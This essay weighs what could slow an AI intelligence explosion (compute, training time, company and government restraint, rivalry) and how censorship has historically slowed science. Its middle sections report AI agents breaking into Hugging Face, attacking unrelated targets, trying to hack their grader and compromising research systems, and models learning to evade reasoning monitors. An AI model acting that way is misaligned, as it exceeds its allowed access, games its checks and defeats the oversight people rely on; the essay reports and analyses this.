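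If σ is below 1, there is a ceiling on how much AI researchers can speed up software progress, but that ceiling can be high if σ is close to 1. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, works through a case in which σ is about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. Progress would stop accelerating at that point, but 30 years of software progress in one year would be hard for anyone to steer. If labour and compute have equal weight, the maximum speed-up is 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is about 270 times when σ is 0.89. When σ is 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, unlimited labour would speed up progress by only 35 per cent.

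### Small experiments and large models

Researchers could get around the limit by learning more from small experiments. They already predict how a large model will perform by training a series of smaller ones, and AI might get much better at this. The AI Futures Project expects runaway progress to come mainly from research taste, since an AI that chooses better experiments learns more with the same chips. In its December 2025 model, AI could go from matching the best human researchers to superintelligence within months, or progress could stall until the company got more computing power.

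Small experiments are of limited use if the best ideas work only at large scale. The transformer greatly outperforms older designs in large training runs, but not in small ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If better algorithms necessarily depend on scale, even a brilliant new one might bring little benefit until a company had enough chips to exploit it. Another possible explanation is that researchers looked for methods that suit large models because they expected models to keep growing. In that case, they could look for other kinds of improvement if the growth stopped.

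Better algorithms have nevertheless driven much of the recent progress. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of it to them, and the rest to bigger training runs and more spending on data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Such figures are uncertain because outsiders have little data on the computing power used to train models since 2024. They usually estimate software progress as the growth in capability that isn't explained by growth in compute. If they overestimate the growth in compute, they underestimate both software's contribution and r.

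Even if better algorithms account for most of the progress, AI might still need a great many chips to run the experiments that find them. OpenAI's reported spending for 2024 suggests that these experiments can cost far more than training the final model.

### What researchers expected from 900 times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine full automation. Each employee would have 30 AI copies that think 30 times as fast as a person, which makes 900 times as much labour. Computing power for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough additional computing power to run the copies. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports that the researchers expected AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast.

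Most of them said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour would not bring an enormous speed-up. They expected small experiments to gain the most, because these are limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code. But one warned that results from small models might not carry over to larger ones. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers works well for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-2, so researchers who tested the idea only on small models could have dropped it.

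They disagreed most about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One thought good researchers already choose well and noisy results limit how much anyone can improve. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, and AI might find more of those. A third suggested having the copies work on hard problems and training the next model on what the copies wrote, which would need relatively little experimentation.

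Five people from Forethought's own network are a small and probably optimistic sample, and they answered before AI agents could do much research. Still, their range roughly matches Davidson's formula, which predicts that 900 times the labour would make software progress about ten times as fast if σ is 0.83. The match is only rough because the researchers were judging all AI progress, not just software. But both suggest that full automation would speed up progress a lot, and that the speed-up would level off unless AI also finds ways to need fewer experiments.

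### Chips, power and the length of a training run

Even with unlimited experiments, software can't improve forever on the same chips, so r must eventually fall below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that efficiency could rise by between 6 and 16 factors of ten after full automation before reaching its limits, equal to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. The range depends heavily on guesses, but even the low end is a millionfold gain. In the example with r at 1.2, software reaches a millionfold gain after 7.2 of the 7.7 months, so a ceiling there would come too late to prevent a runaway.

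The supply of chips is a nearer limit. The world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If nothing can substitute for running experiments, that growth would limit how fast AI improves, and progress would continue without exploding. AI could help design better chips, and revenue from AI could pay for more of them, but building factories takes years.

Prices already suggest that chips are scarce. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the price of computing rose by 30 per cent in four months in early 2026, after falling by about 30 per cent a year. Todd isn't sure whether the rise was temporary. But renting a chip cost about $2 an hour, and one chip could run about ten GPT-5-level AI workers, so the price could rise a lot if AI workers became as capable as people. Higher prices would encourage manufacturers to make more chips, but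 in the meantime each experiment would cost more.

Chips also need electricity and data centres. Cunningham and colleagues list power and capital among the things that could slow the growth of computing. They also cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

Time may be the hardest limit to remove. The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, but a new model can't help with research until it exists, and a large training run can take three months or more. Ord shows that the mathematical singularity in the equations therefore requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero, quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. If each generation takes at least three months, at most twelve fit into three years, and twelve finite improvements add up to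 a finite one, however large each is. If the time does shrink quickly enough, the total improvement becomes infinite even if each generation adds only the same fixed amount.

AI could shorten the cycle by making training more efficient, or avoid part of it by improving a finished model instead of training a new one. Ord still thinks the cycle is highly unlikely to get arbitrarily short, and he expects any explosive growth to be faster than exponential but not infinite. That would rule out the economists' singularity in its strict form, but not Vinge's, because people could still lose the ability to foresee or steer what came next if each three-month generation brought a bigger jump than the last.

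## Whether rising capability leads to delay

Chips, electricity and training time limit how fast AI research can go. People can also slow it deliberately, and they may have more reason to as AI becomes more capable. A stronger system can cause a worse accident, which frightens the public and pushes governments to make rules. Stronger systems are also harder to check, so a careful company needs more time before using or selling them. If these pressures grow faster than the pressure to compete, progress will slow as the singularity gets closer.

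In 2026 rising capability led to incidents, alarm and some restrictions. But by December the restrictions seemed to have delayed the leading companies' research by weeks at most.

### The Hugging Face incident and the calls to slow down

Much of the alarm dates from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI said the agents had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal", according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a more alarming account in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that the agents worked as a swarm, attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them.

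Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. Some researchers think the word "rogue" makes the agents sound too human, since they were working on a goal people had set. Amodei is more worried about a swarm with the same flaws and greater abilities. He fears that within six to twelve months such a swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

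On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company understood how to align and monitor AI well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. (Aligning an AI means getting it to try to do the right thing by human standards.) He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

Amodei made his own appeal six days later. He had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. Now he thought that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster. He proposed that companies first let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries then agree on common limits, and that democratic governments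 finally try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman quickly promised to let in evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the American government for regulation. In November Christiano went further and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better, according to Mowshowitz.

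In June Anthropic said it would support a pause if several leading companies in several countries stopped on the same terms. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't consider this a genuine call to slow down. The offer commits Anthropic to very little, because it depends on other companies stopping too. Since then, however, Anthropic has accepted some delays on its own.

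### Why stronger models are harder to check

Pachocki suggests that rising capability could slow further progress even without public fear. OpenAI's main safety tool is reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. The company avoids rewarding or punishing that reasoning in training, so training doesn't directly encourage the model to hide a bad plan there.

Monitoring models' reasoning works less well as they improve. Their reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, which the company does have to supervise. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and at solving problems without writing it out. Pachocki therefore expects AI progress to be "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring".

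But poor monitoring slows a company only if the company refuses to go ahead without good monitoring. A company can train a model it doesn't understand, whereas a shortage of chips stops an experiment whether or not the managers are careful.

Rising capability also gives companies a reason to hurry. Pachocki's best argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people will need them to defend against other dangerous AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) calls this circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. A defender may need the better model, so the argument isn't a logical mistake. But a frightening new ability can therefore speed up development as easily as slow it down.

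### What OpenAI's restrictions did to its research

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on the effects of its own restrictions. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service it used for training and then restored it with much tighter controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, on its newest models intended for release. The computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply.

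On 7 August early evidence suggested that one of those models, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, so OpenAI confined it to more secure systems. OpenAI reports that over the next week the computing power given to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2 per cent. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

Those figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in question and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the computing "moved rather than stopped", even at a company that wanted the restriction to work.

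Research may have slowed even though the chips stayed busy. Researchers may have switched to less useful experiments, and some questions can be studied only on the newest model. The figures also cover only one week. Still, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after confining it.

The Next Web also reports that safety monitoring adds 20 per cent to OpenAI's computing needs. If computing power grows threefold a year, as Kwa estimates, a company that needs 20 per cent more is about two months behind where it would otherwise be. The delay doesn't grow unless that percentage keeps rising.

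The broader measurements show no slowdown either. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before covers the year to October, which includes the months of greatest alarm. Progress might have been faster without the restrictions, but two weeks is only 4 per cent of a year.

### Anthropic's threshold and its November delays

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company crosses it only if it observes or expects a doubled pace of progress and AI is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Early in November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra thinks it already had.

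A company that didn't want to cross the threshold could argue that the requirement about causes isn't met. If, as Tadepalli suspects, AI makes researchers more productive and the company responds by buying them more chips, it could attribute the acceleration to the chips. But AI only has to be a plausible cause, and METR's judgement that AI accounts for most of the acceleration easily meets that test.

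The definition determines when progress counts as dramatic, not how much the company should then slow down. The delays Anthropic has announced are voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed rules for AI companies and described the steps Anthropic was already taking. Parekh notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

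Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior researchers, from capability work to safety and security. This could slow capability research more than losing that many people normally would, because AI now writes most of the code and the company is short of experienced judgement.

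The delay may set progress back by less than six weeks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay applies to pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research. Researchers can keep testing ideas in the meantime, so the training run will start later but with better methods.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. At present, even that wait would slow research only moderately, because a new model takes months to build and researchers can keep using the old one in the meantime.

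The wait would matter more if an intelligence explosion began. Suppose AI became able to design and train its successor in a week. Without a wait, there could be 52 generations in a year, each building on the last. With a 14-day wait there could be at most 17, and with a 90-day wait only three or four. The law would be setting a minimum time between generations, which Ord points out prevents infinite growth. But Amodei's proposal covers models that are "significantly more capable", so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements.

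### Delayed releases and delayed research

A company can delay selling a model without delaying its use in research, though news reports often treat all these measures as slowdowns.

| Measure in 2026 | Effect on release | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its newest models | May delay them by about two weeks | Stops one kind of training while other work continues |
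| OpenAI confines Astra to secure systems | Doesn't prevent release in September | Moves most of the affected computing to other models |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Delays them until its filters against misuse improve | Leaves staff free to use the models |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | Delays the next model by at least six weeks | Delays that model but not other experiments |
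| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in capability research | None | Delays the new model's help by two weeks |

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that those models have been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some staff think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and outsiders can't examine the models, but both companies' replies were consistent with the report. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

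One proposal under discussion is to keep future frontier models inside the companies that build them. That would delay economic change, because other businesses can't reorganise around a model they can't use. It would do much less to delay a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which a company could build and use without selling it. An Anthropic mathematician, for example, used an unreleased version of Claude to produce the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

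Withholding a model could speed up research for a while, since the chips that would have served customers could run experiments instead. Over a longer period, the company would lose revenue it could have spent on more chips. Withholding a model wouldn't necessarily be safer either. Anthropic told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

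Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold Mythos delayed only the model's release, but it changed what the company asked of governments. In 2025 Anthropic mainly supported laws requiring AI companies to disclose more. By June 2026 Amodei wanted governments to regulate frontier models as they regulate aircraft, with mandatory technical testing.

### Public opinion and American politics

Laws could slow research at every company at once, and most Americans seem to want a slowdown. For several years, polls have found that far more of them want AI development slowed down than sped up.

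Such answers are easy to give, and people who want slower progress may not vote on it. But the Democrats did well in November's midterm elections, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that calls for new restrictions on AI development are growing as the balance of power in Washington shifts.

A new law would still need President Trump's signature. In September, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". But the White House later published an accord on superintelligence that, according to Amodei, supports steps such as placing evaluators inside companies.

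Even a willing government might act too late. The new Congress doesn't take office until January 2027, and a complicated law can easily take more than a year to pass and enforce. If the AI Futures Project is right that an SAR will probably arrive in 2027, only voluntary restraint or emergency measures could delay it. If sceptics such as Erdil are right and full automation takes until about 2040, governments would have plenty of time to make rules that affect the date.

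### Whether a rival would get there first

Vinge argued in 1993 that progress towards the singularity would continue even if every government dreaded it. He thought that because automation brings economic, military and even artistic advantages, a ban only ensures that someone else gets there first.

Amodei partly agrees. He calls a complete stop "infeasible and undesirable", in part because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January he had described AI as "such a glittering prize" that people would find it very hard to restrain.

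According to Parekh, Amodei thinks that the leading American companies are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to twelve months. A company acting alone could therefore delay by a few months at most before a rival overtook it. If all the American companies slowed down together, they could delay by six to twelve months. Amodei wants a delay of a year or two, which is longer than either lead, so he needs either an agreement with China or a way to slow China down. He supports both talks and tighter controls on exports to China.

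Agreement is difficult even among American companies because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors, so Amodei has asked the government for waivers. An international pause would be harder. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls Anthropic's June proposal an extremely complex process of arms control. The two governments have at least taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

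Commercial pressure works in the same direction as national rivalry. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped, because if they stop, less careful people will take their place, and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Employees told Mills they feared executives would put profits first. Anthropic announced its training delay less than two weeks after selling shares to the public, and its share price rose about 8 per cent in early trading that day. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, though one morning's trading can't show that they like restraint.

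In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic helps create the race it complains about. Amodei says a leading company is best placed to persuade others to copy its safety practices, but he admits staying ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set a good example from second place. He also thinks America's lead over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

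The threat from rivals is probably smaller than their distance behind the leader suggests, because they learn from the leader. If the leader slows down, followers have less to copy and must discover more for themselves. They might catch up quickly and then advance more slowly than the leader would have.

### Technologies that people have slowed

Vinge's claim is too strong as a general rule, because people have held back valuable technologies for decades. Nuclear power supplied about 17 per cent of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s and supplies about 9 per cent now. Accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 turned many people against it, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. Rising costs and slower than expected growth in demand for electricity also held nuclear power back. They were the main reasons American utilities cancelled every reactor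 they ordered between 1974 and the Three Mile Island accident.

Human genetic engineering is a clearer case of restraint on principle. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Most complied, and the work resumed under safety rules after a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975. That delay lasted only months, but the restraint on changing genes that children inherit has lasted much longer. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. No country has since adopted the procedure in ordinary medicine.

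Vinge argued that a less scrupulous country would seize the advantage when others held back, but editing human embryos offered little advantage. An edited child takes twenty years to grow up, and parents can already avoid many inherited diseases by testing embryos. A country that gives up nuclear power can burn gas or build wind farms instead. Countries gave up little by holding back in both cases, because the benefits were slow to arrive or available in other ways.

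Weapons fit Vinge's argument better. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. The programme offered a military advantage, and the treaty provided for no inspections that might have exposed the cheating.

AI is more like weapons in this respect. A company or army that gives up better AI has no obvious substitute, and the benefits can arrive within weeks. Unlike a reactor, AI can also help build its successor. If r, the returns to research, is above 1, a country that keeps going while others pause could gain a lead that grows by itself.

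The physical side of AI looks more like nuclear power. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres whose size and electricity use are hard to hide. Inspectors could count them much more easily than they could find a secret laboratory growing bacteria. But better software keeps reducing the computing power needed for a given level of capability. Governments that signed a treaty limiting computing power would therefore have to keep agreeing to lower the limit as cheating became easier and more rewarding.

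## Whether censorship slows science and invention

Censorship could delay a singularity by slowing the research that leads to it. Economists have found that restrictions on publishing and reading usually reduce research in the affected fields, sometimes by a quarter or more. But the damage varies a great deal. Soviet physicists did brilliant work under a dictatorship, and the Manhattan Project built an atomic bomb in secret.

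### The case for open criticism

New ideas mostly combine old ones. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke then built a vacuum pump, and by 1707 Denis Papin had a model steam engine. In *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) uses this example to show how science and technology help each other advance. Torricelli's work contradicted Aristotle, who had taught that a vacuum was impossible. If an authority had suppressed that work, the steam engine might have come later, and nobody would have known about the delay.

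The loss can be larger than the share of ideas that an authority removes, because each banned idea can no longer be combined with others. A hundred ideas can form 4,950 pairs, but eighty can form only 3,160, so banning a fifth of the ideas removes 36 per cent of the pairs. However, most combinations are useless, and a censor doesn't choose ideas at random.

Mokyr (2017), in *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment*, thinks Europe pulled ahead of other regions after 1500 largely because nobody could control its market for ideas. He describes how rulers competed for famous scholars. Vincenzo Viviani had been a student of Galileo, whom the Inquisition condemned in 1633. In 1666 the kings of France and Poland both offered Viviani well-paid posts, so the Grand Duke of Tuscany made him court mathematician to keep him. Scholars also belonged to an international network, the Republic of Letters,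 in which they earned a reputation by publishing discoveries rather than keeping them secret, and by finding fault with one another's work.

Anyone who wanted to suppress an idea therefore had to suppress it in many places at once. Erasmus, for example, moved between Leuven, England and Basel and spent time in Turin and Venice, according to VoxEU. Mokyr doesn't think the outcome was inevitable. *Mokyr on Enlightenment* (2017), a blog post, quotes his view that fairly small changes to history could have left Europe under a Catholic regime hostile to new ideas.

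The physicist David Deutsch argues more broadly in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then find their mistakes by criticising the guesses. He argues that most societies in history suppressed criticism so thoroughly that they barely changed within a lifetime. He thinks the damage spreads well beyond any forbidden subject, because people who learn never to question authority lose the habit of criticism that science depends on.

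Deutsch's argument, taken strictly, implies that a dictatorship should be bad at every science. By Mokyr's argument, a field can do well under one if its members can still compete and disagree.

### Four kinds of restriction

| Kind | What it does | How it slows research | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned ideas | Forbids people to publish or teach a claim | Nobody can build on the claim or correct the official view | The Church's ban on Copernicus's theory |
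| Blocked access | Keeps people from reading what others have published | Researchers miss new results and repeat old work | China's block on Google |
| State secrecy | Keeps findings from enemies, and so from most other people | Outsiders can't use the findings, and insiders may not know what their colleagues know | Secret American patents in the Second World War |
| Self-censorship | Leads people to avoid work that might cause trouble | Talent moves to safer subjects | Descartes's decision not to publish *The World* |

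State secrecy can amount to censorship. When a patent office forbids a private inventor to publish, the inventor is in much the same position as an author whose book a censor has banned.

Self-censorship is the hardest kind of censorship to measure, because a count of banned books misses those that writers withhold. In 1633 René Descartes was preparing to publish *The World*, in which the Earth goes round the Sun, when he heard that the Inquisition had condemned Galileo. Descartes lived in the Dutch Republic, out of the Inquisition's reach, but he withheld the book, and it was published only after his death.

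### The Church and Italian scholars

The Catholic Church ran perhaps the largest censorship programme in history. It issued its first Roman list of prohibited books in 1559 and its last in 1948. Its attitude to new ideas hardened quickly. Pope Clement VII heard about Copernicus's theory in 1533 and liked it, but in 1616 the Church declared the theory absurd and heretical.

*Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (Blasutto and de la Croix, 2023) covers nearly 3,000 published scholars who belonged to Italian universities and academies between 1400 and 1750. It counts each scholar's publications in modern library catalogues, including later editions. Between 1470 and 1539 the median scholar in Italy had 93 publications, compared with 53 in Europe as a whole. By 1680–1749 the Italian median had fallen to 27, while Europe's was 51 and Britain's was 137.

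The Church mostly censored the best-known authors. The median censored author had about 13 times as many publications as the median scholar in 1470–1539, but only about six times as many in 1680–1749. Blasutto and de la Croix think the ratio fell because talented people had moved to subjects the Church approved of. Michelangelo Ricci, the mathematician to whom Torricelli described his barometer in 1644, gave up mathematics and became an authority on canon law.

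To estimate how much censorship mattered, Blasutto and de la Croix built a model in which each generation learns from the books of the one before. Authors write either books that comply with Church teaching or "revolutionary" ones. Let R be the number of revolutionary authors for each compliant one, and β the share of revolutionary books that the Church keeps from readers. Their equations then simplify to:

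R in the next period = (1 − β) × R²

Each period lasts 70 years. R is squared because revolutionary work benefits in two ways from being common. Readers come across more of it, and they inherit a better stock of ideas to build on.

Without censorship, R has a tipping point of 1, above which it grows and below which it shrinks. Blasutto and de la Croix estimate β at 18 per cent, which raises the tipping point to 1/0.82, or about 1.22. In 1470–1539 about 52 per cent of authors were revolutionary, so R was a little under 1.1. It would have risen without censorship but fell with it. By 1680–1749, 29 per cent of authors were revolutionary, compared with 62 per cent in the model without censorship.

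According to the model, the average logarithm of publications per scholar would have been 43 per cent higher by then if the Church had not censored books. That means roughly six times as many publications for a typical scholar, which would have put Italy near the British level. About half the effect comes from later authors having fewer revolutionary books to learn from, and half from authors moving into compliant work. Italy also got poorer over these centuries, but in the model this had only about a quarter of the effect of censorship.

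These figures depend heavily on the model, since nobody can observe an Italy without the Church's list. The result is so large partly because R happened to start between the two tipping points. If R had started at 0.9, compliant work would have taken over anyway, and if it had started at 1.3, an 18 per cent rate of censorship would not have stopped the revolutionaries. In the model's favour, it reproduces Britain's rise fairly closely when Blasutto and de la Croix remove censorship and start with a smaller stock of knowledge. But Britain differed from Italy in many other ways, and counting publications gives a book of poems the same weight as a book of physics.

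Italy's loss was also much larger than Europe's. Blasutto and de la Croix suggest that the Church's opposition to the idea that matter is made of atoms may help explain why Newton, rather than an Italian, developed the particle theory of light. If so, censorship affected where the theory appeared more than whether it did. They also cite the historian Judith Grabiner, who thinks seventeenth-century mathematics had too much momentum and too many successes for philosophical objections to stop it.

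### Banned books that people could still read

A ban was often less complete than its wording suggests. In an essay, Hannah Marcus describes surviving copies of banned scientific and medical books from Italian libraries. The Catholic Church had banned Conrad Gesner's *History of Animals* because he was a Protestant, but it let Catholics keep many such books if they removed the offending parts.

The owner of one copy of Gesner's book wrote inside it that the inquisitor of Pisa had given permission to read it "without danger of anathema". They had altered the letters of Gesner's name into nonsense and crossed out Luther and Erasmus, but the picture of the moose is still there. The Church also asked local experts in Pisa to lead the correction of medical and philosophical books by heretics, and physicians could apply for licences to read prohibited works.

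This arrangement still had drawbacks. Someone had to read each book closely, decide what to remove and then cut, ink or paste over it. A poor student was less likely to get permission than a well-connected physician. A doctor could still learn as much from a medical book after its author's name was removed, but no astronomer could learn Copernicus's theory from a book that left out the motion of the Earth.

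### Scientists cut off from foreign research

The First World War shows more directly what happens when scientists can't read one another's work. The fighting delayed foreign journals and stopped international conferences, and afterwards Allied scientists boycotted colleagues from Germany and its former allies. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied papers in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. The share of citations to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations of research from home.

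Scientists were more likely unaware of the enemy's new papers than unwilling to cite them, since they went on citing the enemy's pre-war papers about as much as before.

Iaria and colleagues then compared scientists who had depended on foreign research with those who had depended on research from their own side. American biochemists had relied heavily on German work, while American biologists had relied more on American work. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on enemy research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new terms that later appeared in patents. The most productive scientists had the largest losses. The effect was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the top 1 per cent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent.

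The war disrupted much more than reading, but comparing American biochemists with American biologists removes many of its other effects, because both groups lived in the same country at war. The results hold when Iaria and colleagues leave out chemists, many of whom were developing weapons.

A more recent test came in 2010, when Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and the dispute that followed left users in mainland China without its search engine. Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, compared 1,141 economists in mainland China with 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan, who could still use Google. The mainland economists' output fell by 28 per cent and their citations by 30 per cent, after adjusting for the number of co-authors.

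Output again fell most among the economists whose earlier work had the most impact, by 39.5 per cent in the top quarter compared with 20 per cent in the bottom quarter. It also fell by only about 20 per cent among economists with foreign co-authors, who could hear about new work from colleagues.

A fall of 28 per cent seems a lot for the loss of one search engine, when researchers could still use a Chinese one and go directly to journals' websites. The fall also began in 2011, the year after Google left, although economics journals often take between six and eighteen months to accept a paper. Hussinger and Palladini suggest that authors needed Google to answer referees' last questions about papers already under review. If so, some of the papers were only delayed, which would help explain why the effect faded. They found no effect among authors who published in the top journals, though that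 group was very small. Their sample included only economists who had published both before and after 2010, so it doesn't cover those who began their careers after Google left.

China blocked Google's remaining services on 1 June 2014. *Shadow of the great firewall* (Zheng and Wang, 2020) compared American patents by inventors in China with similar patents by inventors in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, inventors in China drew on a narrower range of knowledge, closer to what they already knew, and the economic value of their inventions fell by about 8 per cent, or $57,000 each. The effect was stronger in technologies close to science and weaker for inventors with many collaborators.

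The papers and patents themselves were still online, but Zheng and Wang argue that a search engine saves time and also leads people to knowledge they would not have known to look for. Some people could get round the block, but not easily. Hussinger and Palladini cite a 2015 survey at Tsinghua University, one of China's best, in which only 26 per cent of respondents said they could do so regularly.

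The effect on companies may have lasted longer than the effect on economists. Kong, Lin and colleagues, in *Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation*, found that innovation at Chinese firms that relied on foreign knowledge fell substantially and persistently after Google's exit. These studies show that the people they studied did less than they probably would have with better access, but not that China as a whole stopped advancing.

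### Secret patents

During the Second World War the US Patent Office ordered more than 11,000 applicants to keep their inventions secret. An inventor who disobeyed risked a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. At the height of the war the orders covered more than half of new applications in fields such as radar and cryptography. The government lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945, so some inventions had been secret for years and others for only a few months. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) compares the two groups.

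Long secrecy delayed the inventions that built on these patents. Among companies without government research contracts, a secret patent filed in 1945 was nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than one filed in 1940, after allowing for the difference between ordinary patents filed in those years. The gap was clearest in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original, and then faded. A generation of follow-up work was therefore missing, although other inventors had not forgotten the ideas for good.

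Companies that received many secrecy orders were also more likely to stop patenting in the affected technologies, and the effect lasted until at least 1960, long after the orders had ended. Small companies without government contracts reacted most. Some companies may have kept inventing without applying for patents, but Gross thinks it is more likely that they changed what they worked on. Large companies would find it easier to protect inventions in other ways, so they would probably have reacted most if companies were only avoiding patents.

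Secrecy achieved its purpose. Gross found that new technical words from the secret patents, such as "radar", became much more common in print only after 1945. He found no measurable loss of later citations for companies with government research contracts. These companies could ask permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, and the government wanted their products.

### Lysenko and the Soviet physicists

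The Soviet government suppressed genetics while another science flourished. Soviet genetics had been among the best in the world in the 1920s and early 1930s. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected the idea of genes and claimed that plants could pass on changes caused by their environment, such as the effects of cold. Stalin supported him. The police arrested Lysenko's most famous opponent, the plant scientist Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

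In August 1948 Lysenko announced that the Communist Party's leadership had approved his views, and the Soviet state effectively banned genetics. Geneticists lost their jobs, and universities taught Lysenko's theory instead. In 1953, James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in Cambridge. Lysenko kept much of his power until 1964, so Soviet biologists missed most of the first two decades of molecular genetics.

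This is close to the process Deutsch describes. Lysenko's mistakes were ordinary scientific ones, and other biologists knew how to expose them. The mistakes lasted so long because people who criticised them could lose their careers or their lives.

Soviet physicists lived under the same dictator and political censorship as Soviet geneticists. The police arrested Lev Landau, one of the best physicists, in 1938 and held him for a year. They also sent Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, to a labour camp. Party philosophers attacked relativity and quantum mechanics, and in 1949 officials planned but then cancelled a conference that might have done to physics what Lysenko had done to genetics. According to a well-known story, which some historians doubt, the head of the atomic project had warned that the bomb could not be built without relativity and quantum mechanics.

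The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, launched the first satellite in 1957 and put the first person into space in 1961. Lev Landau won a Nobel Prize in 1962, and Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov shared one in 1964 for work that led to the laser. Spies had supplied much of the first bomb's design, but espionage can't explain Landau's theories or Sergei Korolev's rockets.

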